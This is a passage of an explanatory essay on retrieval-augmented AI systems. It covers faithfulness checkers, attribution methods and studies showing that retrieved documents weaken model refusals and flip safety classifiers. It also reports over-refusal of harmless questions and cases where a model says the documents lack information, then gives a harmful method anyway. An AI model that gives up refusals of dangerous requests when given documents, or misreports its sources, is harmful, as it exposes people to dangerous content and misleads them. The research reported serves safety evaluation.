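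But a checker that searches for evidence and uses a language model to assess it can fail in many of the same ways as the system it checks. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) examines the automated fact-checker DEFAME and finds sources of risk in its pipeline, models and external tools, and in the search engines it uses. If the mistaken blog ranks first for the assistant, it may also rank first for the checker, and other sites may have copied it.

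Outside knowledge is also scarcest where it would be most useful for checking. There may be no public record of the turf supplier apart from its address, and not finding a fine proves little unless the regulator publishes every fine. For the drug, a medical reference would confirm that 40 mg is the maximum dose, so a checker that tested only the stated claim would pass the answer. The checker would also have to search for missing conditions and decide which ones mattered to the reader.

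Outside knowledge can't show whether a citation is accurate. The regulator's records might confirm the fine, but the checker has to read the newspaper report to see whether it supports the answer. The same is true of a company assistant that answers from internal manuals, since no outside reference records how many bolts hold the cover on a particular pump. The checker has to open the manual and compare the answer with it.

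## The view that checks should compare the answer with its passages

Suppose a manual states that eight bolts hold the cover on a pump, and an assistant tells an engineer that there are six. The manual is correct and the answer is fluent and plausible, so a reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the two. The same can be true when an answer treats two people as one, miscites a report or leaves out a condition.

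The operator already has both the answer and the passages, because the system fetches the passages before the model writes. The checker therefore only has to decide whether the answer follows from the passages, without searching for evidence or knowing anything about pumps. This is usually easier than deciding whether the answer is true or might hurt someone. The Munich court that ruled against Google also remarked that an operator can compare its summary with the sources.

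Many operators already compare answers with the retrieved passages. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on oversight for company AI, describes this as the mainstream pattern. The system scores how well the passages support the answer, and it searches again or refuses if the score is too low.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) presents a scoring method that later tools still use. As in *WinSyn*, a language model splits the answer into claims and looks for support for each one in the passages. In *Ragas*, the model writes a brief explanation before each verdict, which can only be yes or no. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

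To test the Ragas score, Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. For each page, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the page's introduction and one without it, and two people decided which answer was more faithful to the page. The Ragas score was higher for the answer the people chose in 95% of pairs. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10, the figure was 72%. This was a fairly easy test, since an answer written without the page is likely to contain several unsupported claims, which are easier to detect than one wrong claim in an otherwise good answer.

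Some later methods distinguish claims that the passages contradict from claims that they don't mention. If the manual doesn't mention bolts, "six" may still be right and the operator could show it with a warning, but the operator should not show it if the manual says eight. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that makes this distinction and also marks the relevant words in the answer and the passages. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method meant to give a human reviewer a small set of passages that support each claim and another set that count against it.

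### Two men called Tom Reed

Suppose someone asks a local-history assistant about Tom Reed, a gardener. The system retrieves a page about him and a concert programme that lists a different Tom Reed. The model writes a short biography with five claims, and a checker tests each one.

| Claim in the answer | Checked against both passages | Checked against the gardener's page |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Reed opened a nursery in 1998 | Supported | Supported |
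| He breeds climbing roses | Supported | Supported |
| One of his roses won a prize in 2015 | Supported | Supported |
| His nursery opens at weekends | Supported | Supported |
| He plays the cello in the town orchestra | Supported | Unsupported |
| **Score** | **5 / 5 = 1.0** | **4 / 5 = 0.8** |

The correct score is 0.8, but a checker that checks each claim separately can easily give 1.0, because there is a Tom Reed who plays the cello. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports this fault in an established scoring method. In one example, a model combined the birth date of Dick Hanley, a swimmer, with the death date of another Dick Hanley, from American football, as if they were one man. Wikipedia supported every claim, so the biography scored 100%.

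Their remedy is to group the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, find the real person who best fits the group, and check the whole group against that person's page alone. Under this rule, the score of a biography that mixed three men called John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. *Molecular Facts* (2024) describes a different remedy, rewriting each claim to identify the person before checking it. For example, the concert programme does not support the rewritten claim "Tom Reed, the rose breeder, plays the cello".

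Even a correct score of 0.8 can mislead an operator. With the threshold of 0.5 in NVIDIA's sample set-up, the assistant would show the biography. The score would be the same if the fifth claim said that Reed had paid a fine for dumping waste, a claim that could seriously harm him. An operator worried about such claims has to act on each one instead of the average. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* treats any claim that the passages don't support as a violation, but a rule this strict is practical only if the checker seldom makes mistakes.

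### How accurate the checkers are

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers by how well they can tell whether a document supports a statement. Its test has 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, which *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that accepted every claim would therefore score 50%.

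The best scores in November 2026 were about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that figure in *GauntletScore* for a system that combines three models from different companies, and a single model, Nimble, matched it. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have released its verdicts so others can check the result. A year earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an ordinary open model, so the best score has risen by about two points at most.

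The average covers large differences between types of text. These are the results for GauntletScore on four of the sets.

| Test set | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Output of retrieval-augmented systems (RAGTruth) | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| Summaries of news articles (AggreFact-CNN) | 95.0% | 57.9% |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60.5% | 59.5% |
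| Average of all 11 sets | 81.9% | 77.2% |

The news summaries are mostly correct, with perhaps one wrong time or quantity, or two sides swapped. GauntletScore had the best result on the leaderboard for that set, but still missed 24 of the 57 unsupported claims. On the experts' questions, all the leading systems scored about 60%, which is not much better than guessing.

False alarms are a problem here for the same reason as with safety classifiers. RAGTruth had 1,269 unsupported claims and 15,102 supported ones. At the rates in the table, GauntletScore caught about 1,150 of the unsupported claims but also flagged about 2,280 supported ones, so only about a third of its flags were correct.

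Long answers make this worse. Suppose the passages support all five claims in an answer, and the checker accepts 81.9% of such claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept all five only 37% of the time. An operator who blocked every answer with a flagged claim would therefore block most good answers of that length. Deleting the flagged claim, or rechecking it with a slower checker, would be more sensible.

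Checkers can also share the faults of the models they check. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* points out that a language model asked to judge an answer has the same bias towards plausible text as the model that wrote it. Using several different models helps somewhat. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares a cheap checker with a much larger model and finds that they tie on accuracy but make different errors. In GauntletScore, two fast models both accepted a claim with high confidence in about a fifth of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those cases. An operator could accept those claims immediately and spend more on checking the rest.

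### Tracing a statement to a passage

A support check looks for passages that agree with a statement, but these may not be the passages that led the model to write it. Suppose a gardening page warns that salt kills grass as well as dandelions, and the model misreads it and writes that salt spares the grass. No passage agrees with this claim, so a support check can flag it but may not show which passage led to it.

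Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a statement to its cause by removing parts of the passages. Their software starts from a finished answer and divides the passages into pieces, usually sentences. It removes a random selection of the sentences and computes how likely the model would be to write the same statement from the rest. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits the formula

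log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here p is the probability of the statement, d is the number of sentences and b is a constant. The value v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and w₁ is that sentence's weight. If p drops from 0.9 to 0.1 when the first sentence is missing, its weight is about 4.4. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

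In the salt example, the misread warning should receive a high weight. If every weight is close to zero, the model probably relied on parametric knowledge. The method can also expose hidden instructions. In the researchers' tests, it ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined tracing with support checking. They had a Llama 3 model check whether its own answers were correct, and its checks were more reliable when they gave it only the most influential sentences than when they gave it everything.

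Running the model 32 more times for each statement takes a lot of computation, but there are faster methods. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) makes removing passages one at a time more than 300 times faster, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates influence without removing passages. It uses the model's attention weights, which reflect how much each word draws on earlier ones, and takes less than half the time of a single run.

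Removal can fail when two passages contain the same information, since the model can use either. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages. In 13.7% of cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail. Testing only one passage at a time would have suggested that neither mattered. ContextCite removes many sentences at once, which should help, but its formula adds up separate weights, so it cannot fully describe two passages when either would be enough.

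Claims that a model can make from memory are harder still to check. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They classified each claim as coming from the passages or from memory by whether the model gave the new number or the old one. Across six open models of up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. The four largest models still put citations on at least 89% of those claims.

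Abbas and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could pick out the remembered claims. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random remembered claim above a random claim from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the only model they tried it on, and a support checker averaged 0.514 across all six models. The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even with these methods, more than half of the flags would have been wrong.

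The researchers conclude that no support checker, however good, can detect remembered claims. This is true in ordinary use, where the remembered date usually matches the passage. But their experiment is weak evidence for it, because the edited passages no longer contained the remembered date, and a good support checker should have flagged the conflict. The checker they used is much smaller than the models at the top of the leaderboard, although three similar checkers did no better.

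A reader may not care whether a claim came from the model's memory if the passage supports it. The operator has more reason to care, because deleting a bad page will not correct a mistake the model learned in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that there is still no reliable way to verify that retrieved text governs an answer.

### False sources and missing conditions

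Neither method would have stopped the advice to put salt on a lawn, because the mistaken blog supports it. Comparing the answer with its passages can still help trace the error after somebody complains. If the passages support the wrong claim, the error probably came from a bad document, which the operator can remove; otherwise it probably came from the model. *ragR* (2026), a software package that calculates Ragas scores, reports faithfulness alongside scores for the retrieved passages to help separate these two kinds of failure.

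Missing conditions are a more awkward problem, because catching them is among the best reasons to compare the two texts. A Ragas score covers only what the answer states, so an answer that gave the 40 mg dose without the lower limit for kidney disease could still score 1. A careful checker might notice the missing condition, but the scoring method doesn't require it to look for omissions.

### Cost and delay

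A checker has to read the passages again, and Ragas also needs a language model to split the answer into claims. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of lightweight checkers, notes that a strong judge model adds a cost to every question and that splitting answers makes a system more complex. Checking can also delay the answer, as a safety classifier can.

Cheaper checkers have weakened this objection. A decision model picks from a fixed list of labels instead of writing out a judgment, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites work that found such models cheaper and faster than judges that write text. *LatentAudit* (2026) describes a check that uses the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. It added 0.77 milliseconds and reached an AUROC of 0.942 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. But it needs access to those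 activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet seldom have.

### Showing the passages to a safety classifier

If a page explains how to make a poison, an accurate summary of it is dangerous and still gets a perfect support score. An operator also needs a safety classifier, and has to decide whether to show the passages to the classifier. They might help it, for instance by showing whether a turf supplier paid a fine, but they might also distract it.

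In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmless documents change a classifier's verdict. They took 6,795 harmful questions from seven public test sets and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Eight language models used the passages to write 54,179 answers. Five classifiers then judged every question twice, once alone and once with the passages, and did the same for every answer. Three of the classifiers were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general-purpose gpt-oss models that the researchers instructed to act as classifiers.

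The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed for the same question or answer. It averaged 10.9% for questions and 8.4% for answers. Of the flips on questions, 72% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The answers had no safety labels, so the researchers labelled 150 of their flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, the most of any classifier, but on answers it changed its verdict least often of the three Llama Guards. A single passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Passages chosen at random also caused flips, though slightly fewer for most classifiers when they judged answers.

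The passages seem to make classifiers more likely to return a verdict of "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of the verdicts on the questions changed, mostly from wrong to right. A classifier may have learned to associate encyclopaedic text with harmless content, which would make it more accurate on harmless questions but less accurate on dangerous ones.

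Two simple remedies helped little. Longer reasoning cut the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the flips on questions were changes for the worse.

The study covers only five classifiers and one corpus, and it treats any change of verdict as a lack of robustness. That is reasonable for a request to build a bomb, which stays dangerous whatever Wikipedia passages come with it, but not for the claim about the turf supplier, where a record of the fine ought to change the verdict. For requests like those She and colleagues tested, an operator would do better to show the safety classifier only the question and the answer, and leave the passages to a separate support checker.

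## Whether harmless documents can lead to a harmful answer

Harmless documents may make a model less likely to refuse, and its answer may then contain dangerous content from its training, which no check on the documents could find. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether this happens by comparing models' behavior with and without documents.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

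An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled every answer safe or unsafe. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories they fell into rose from 7 to all 16 in the test.

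An and colleagues tested whether Wikipedia had supplied the dangerous information. They had Llama Guard 2 and a larger model, Llama-3-70B, label the paragraphs, and counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both labelled it unsafe. A set of five counted as unsafe if it contained even one unsafe paragraph. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. These are the shares of unsafe answers for seven of the models.

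| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B was about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer with unsafe documents as with safe ones. But unsafe documents were rare, so they contributed little to the total:

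0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%.

The model gave about 82% of its unsafe answers when the retrieved documents were safe. If a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe set of documents with a safe one, and the model had then answered those questions unsafely as often as the rest, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above 0.3%.

Gemma-7B appears to be an exception, but An and colleagues think its safety is misleading. They gave the models 445 harmless questions with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma-7B refused 22.2% of them, often because it failed to find the answer, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. It probably misses harmful information in documents for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a more convincing exception, since it had the highest accuracy on the harmless questions and still gave few unsafe answers to the harmful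 ones.

### Where the harmful content comes from

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when the documents were safe, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, one document explained why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases the model added dangerous details from its parametric knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

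An and colleagues suspect that the cause is a gap in safety training. Developers mostly train models to refuse questions that arrive without documents, and summarising sources is a different task. Relevant documents may also make a topic seem legitimate, and once the model starts answering, it uses any information it has to give a helpful answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The experiment does show that one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and that adding more tended to make it worse.

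The instructions may also have played a part. Models with documents were told to answer from them, while models without documents were not. An and colleagues tried a second instruction that also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, and the results were nearly the same. But the model was told to use the documents in both cases, so the test can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the instruction to use them.

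### Whether it matters what the documents contain

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents, systems in which the model decides whether to search and what to search for. They built the agents on four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and had them search either Wikipedia or the web. Of 200 unsafe prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without search and 68% with Wikipedia, while GPT-4o-mini refused 96% and 85%. On some questions about stereotypes, agents refused less often than versions of the same models that other developers had altered to remove their refusals.

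To find out why safety declined, Yu and colleagues built three agents on Llama-3.2-3B. The first retrieved a single document. The second searched four times and retrieved ten documents each time. The third did the same with better search queries, which raised its score on a standard retrieval test from 16.8% to 49.7%. Most of the decline appeared with the single document. More documents made little difference, and better searches often made the agent slightly safer. They conclude that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

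That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The experiment varied how many documents the agents retrieved and how well they searched, but every agent was looking for documents relevant to the question, and none received documents on an unrelated subject. Yu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the instruction to retrieve and answer outweighs the instruction to be safe. If so, some of the decline would have little to do with documents.

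Harm can also rise less than a fall in refusals suggests. When GPT-4o-mini used Wikipedia, it refused fewer of the 200 prompts, but many of the answers it gave instead were harmless, so its average safety score fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 out of 5. On 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to the safety of Llama-3.2-3B's answers.

### Separating the answer from the topic

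*RAG-Safety-Bench*, the benchmark by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, varies what the documents contain. It was published in September 2026, and its main test puts 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions:

- **No documents.** The model answers from its own knowledge.
- **A document with the answer.** The model receives the Wikipedia article that contains the harmful information.
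- **On-topic documents.** The model receives articles on the same subject that do not contain the answer.
- **Random documents.** The model receives articles on unrelated, harmless subjects, such as birds or botanical gardens.

The researchers gave the documents directly to the models, so no model could look safe just because a search engine missed the dangerous article. They also used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check whether the documents answered the questions. By its ratings, the answer-bearing articles fully answered 57.8% of the questions and partly answered the rest, and the on-topic articles answered none.

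Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy and harm separately. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled an answer accurate if it conveyed the specific harmful information in a reference answer. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. Accurate answers could go unflagged, for instance if they described a crime as a historical event or said the information was for educational purposes. An inaccurate answer could still be harmful if it gave a different dangerous method. Across all models and conditions, about 24% of answers were accurate and 17.4% were harmful.

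The table gives the accuracy figures. The rows for harmless questions come from an existing benchmark, MIRAGE, and show whether a model can use documents at all.

| Questions and documents | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Phi-4-14B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no documents | 5.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Harmless, document with the answer | 90.1% | 87.8% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 82.4% |
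| Harmful, no documents | 25.7% | 6.4% | 26.0% | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| Harmful, document with the answer | 74.9% | 41.3% | 90.7% | 41.0% | 82.9% |
| Harmful, on-topic documents | 8.7% | 4.3% | 18.8% | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Harmful, random documents | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |

All five models could use documents well, so none was safe merely because it used them badly, as Gemma-7B had been in the earlier study. The models that were better at harmless questions tended to be less dangerous on harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. The more capable models may also have had better safety training, but with only five models the correlation could easily be chance.

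The classifiers' results for harm are clearer. In every model, harm was highest when a document contained the answer and lowest when the documents were random. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so. Phi was slightly more harmful than with no documents, though its level of harm was still very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful.

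In one example, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it answered that they did not contain the information, then gave a method learned in training. With random documents, it also answered that the information was missing, but it gave no method. On-topic documents raised Qwen's accuracy only from 15.9% to 17.3%, so much of the added harm probably came from dangerous answers that differed from the reference answers.

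### How far this narrows the earlier claims

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the decline in safety is largely independent of what the system retrieves, since Gemma-3-12B gave the harmful information in 74.9% of cases with one kind of document and 2.0% with another. The finding of An and colleagues also looks less general, because on-topic documents without the answer clearly increased harm in only one of five models.

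But the two studies used different kinds of requests. An and colleagues included requests to write harmful content, such as the climate speech, and a model can write a speech even if no document contains one. *RAG-Safety-Bench* includes only requests for information that a Wikipedia article contains, so its newer result is better evidence about factual questions than about essays, speeches or scam emails. The benchmark also excludes on-topic documents that partly answer the question. An and colleagues excluded only documents that two models labelled unsafe, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have helped a little.

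Indira Saravanan and Fraser also conclude that a long context is not enough to make a model unsafe. The results with random documents support this, but those documents may have been much shorter than the on-topic ones. In the sample record they print, the three random articles total about 8,300 characters and the three on-topic ones about 33,900. If that is typical, the random condition was a rather weak test of length. The answer-bearing condition used only one article, so length can hardly explain why it was the most harmful.

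The benchmark also has the usual limits of a first study. It covers only fairly small open models, English questions and one corpus, Wikipedia, and each model answered each question once per condition. It excludes commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

### Refusing to help and failing to find the answer

Random documents produced the safest behaviour partly because they contained nothing the models could use to answer. Models given documents were instructed to use only those documents, so a model with three articles about gardening could decline a question about explosives without considering whether the question was dangerous.

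Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort 4,065 refusals by their stated reason. Refusals for lack of information were generally more common with on-topic documents than with no documents, and most common with random ones. When Phi-4-14B was asked a question about causing deaths without any documents, it replied that the request was inappropriate and suggested contacting the authorities. When it was given random documents with the same question, it replied only that they did not cover the subject.

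Both replies are safe, but only the first suggests that the model has a safeguard. Cases where a document contains the answer test willingness better, because a model that still refuses probably isn't doing so for lack of information. Even the two most cautious models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, gave the harmful information in about 41% of those cases.

Sorting refusals is not entirely reliable. Claude agreed with human annotators about 85% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements involved replies that the humans did not consider refusals. In these replies, the model began by apologising for lacking information and then answered anyway, as Qwen had done. A check based only on an opening apology would count such answers as safe.

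### How well the safety judges agree

All of these harm rates depend on the judges. *RAG-Safety-Bench* used three safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The researchers measured agreement between each pair with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs.

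Llama Guard flagged 14.1% of answers and WildGuard 19.6%. If they had flagged answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed about 72% of the time. A kappa of 0.66 therefore implies that they agreed on about 90% of answers. The other pairs agreed on about 85%. Disagreement on 10% or 15% of answers is large, given that the majority vote flagged only 17.4% of them.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects different definitions of harm. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and a guide to a scam may not fit any of these categories. But it flagged more answers about radiological weapons than either of the others did.

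The conditions generally ranked the same whichever judge the researchers used, so the conclusion that answer-bearing documents are worse than random ones is more reliable than any particular rate. Comparisons between models also need care. When She and colleagues tested how documents affect safety classifiers, the documents changed the same classifier's verdicts more often on answers from some models than from others. Answers from Gemma-7B, for example, had the fewest changed verdicts with two classifiers and the most with another.

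### Pages that warn against the harm

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran the closest test on commercial models in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page by its stance, from opposing the request to helping someone carry it out. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Across eight open models, the average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with the most helpful pages. It rose to 2.25 even with pages that opposed the request, such as safety warnings. Seven of the eight models scored higher with these pages than without any, and the increase was statistically reliable in five. In one case, a model that had refused a request wrote a detailed threat when given a page of emergency instructions for fire wardens. The harmful details were often absent from the page, which suggests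 they came from the model.

The pages' topic mattered here too. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the pages with irrelevant ones, the average score fell to 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. Their instructions still told the model to use the page, so that wording alone can't explain the increase seen with the original pages. However, the irrelevant pages may have made it easier for the models to refuse.

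The results also suggest that *RAG-Safety-Bench* was right to single out Qwen-2.5-7B. With pages that opposed the request, its score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, one of the two largest increases. The 14-billion-parameter version's score rose about as much, but the 32-billion version's rose by only 0.18. Larger models are not completely protected, though. Yu and colleagues tested four Gemma models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and all refused less often when they could search Wikipedia. On the 200 unsafe prompts, the refusal rate fell by 31 percentage points in the smallest model and 6 in the largest. On a harder set of harmful tasks, the largest model refused 70% of the tasks with Wikipedia and 91% without it.

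Nawal and colleagues found much smaller effects in several commercial models. Pages that opposed the request raised the score by 0.09 for GPT-4 and by 0.07 for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The increases were larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.39) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.61). None of these is a flagship model of late 2026, but the results suggest that the problem is not an unavoidable result of retrieval, since some developers had nearly eliminated it even in these older models.

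The study compares where operators of weaker models could place a check. When Llama Guard 3 judged the pages alone, it flagged only 39.4% of those that would directly help with the harmful request and left 75% of all pages unflagged. When it judged the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones. But it was relying mostly on the request, because it flagged only 35.0% of the same pages when the researchers replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarise.

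Checking the answers worked better at reducing high scores. Without a filter, 47.1% of the answers that the open models wrote with a page scored 3 or more. When Llama Guard 3 checked the finished answers, the figure fell to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% for answers written without a page. But the filter had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which would be far too high for most products.

### Bias from screened documents

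Bias is another form of harm, and it may not be visible in any single document. *No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with document collections that contained different amounts of biased material. In one task, the models predicted from a student's details whether the student's reading score was high or low, and the researchers compared the predictions for boys and girls.

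More bias in the documents generally produced more bias in the answers, but retrieval often made the answers less fair even when the researchers had removed all the biased samples. All four models became less fair on the reading task. On a separate set of questions about stereotypes, most categories of bias got worse, and bias about age, gender and social class got consistently worse in the two GPT models.

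Hu and colleagues attribute this to confidence. The only fair answer to some questions is that there is not enough information. For example, nobody can tell which of two people forgot an appointment from their ages alone. When given documents, the models chose "I do not know" less often, and some of the answers they gave instead followed a stereotype. Even a true, unbiased story about one forgetful grandfather might be enough to make a model more likely to blame the older person.

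Screening for only the best-known biases was even less reliable. GPT-4o's answers about race became less fair when the collection contained biased material about nationality, even though the material about race was fair. But the pattern was not consistent. Bias about physical appearance sometimes decreased when the collection contained biased material on other subjects.

Summarising the documents before the model read them reduced bias more than the other methods the researchers tried. They tested this only on a collection of entirely biased material, so it may not help as much with screened documents. Checking answers one at a time would not easily find this kind of harm either. A prediction that one boy will read poorly looks reasonable on its own, and the bias shows only when somebody compares that prediction with those for hundreds of other students.

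### Harmful passages and harmless questions

Retrieved documents can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Suppose someone asks how to store weedkiller safely, and one of the retrieved passages describes how to poison a neighbour's dog. The other passages may answer the question well, but the model may refuse because of that one.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two small models harmless questions along with mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose, and most often on questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Two small models are too few to show how common such refusals are in general.

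Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the two most cautious models in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. This caution may be a drawback, since a model that reacts strongly to dangerous text will also refuse some harmless questions. Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions to 4.3% by adjusting its internal activations while it generated text. They chose the settings using part of the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

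Filtering the passages has a clear advantage here, because removing the passage about the dog would let the model answer the question about storage. A safety classifier that checked only the refusal would not flag it.

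## Whether true sources can be joined into a damaging answer

An answer can seriously harm someone even when every document behind it is accurate. A model may attach one company's lawsuit to another company, or repeat a medical figure without the condition that limits it. It may also collect true facts about a person that did little harm while they were scattered across a dozen websites. The first two errors have already brought Google lawsuits and bad press. Concern about collecting true facts is older than search engines, and some of the best arguments about it come from American disputes over criminal records and state secrets.

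### A lawsuit against other companies

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In the complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025), the company alleges that in September 2024 its employees read in an AI Overview that Wolf River was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The Overview cited four pages in support, but the company says the Attorney General had never sued it. No court has tested these allegations.

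| Page the Overview cited | What it contained, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales | Nothing about the Attorney General suing Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Nothing about such a lawsuit |
| Attorney General's announcement of April 2022 | A lawsuit against ten solar-related parties, none of them Wolf River |
| KROC News article on the same lawsuit | The names of the companies sued, with no mention of Wolf River |

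The lawsuit was real, but it was against other firms. PPC Land reports that none of the cited sources mentioned Wolf River. That seems to be wrong, since the same Overview also cited a Better Business Bureau review of Wolf River lower down. The complaint also doesn't claim that the newspaper article left the company out. If one page connected Wolf River with complaints about solar sales and another described a lawsuit over solar sales, the model could easily have joined them. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the false story was so detailed.

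The searches may have contributed too. Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. If no such lawsuit existed, the closest matches were bound to be pages about other companies' lawsuits. The question about eating rocks had a similar problem, but it turned up a joke, while this search turned up an official announcement and local news.

Other searches produced different versions. In one, the state had sued Wolf River in 2022 for misleading customers about savings. In another, it had sued in March 2024, and Wolf River was one of several solar lenders. The Attorney General did sue four lenders that month, but Wolf River says it has never lent anyone money for a solar system. A third version included court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

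Wolf River alleges that three customers ended contracts worth about $364,000 in total in March 2025 because of these answers. It says one of them cancelled a $150,000 order even though the chief executive had explained that the story was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, so the cancellations it describes in detail account for only a small part of the damages it seeks.

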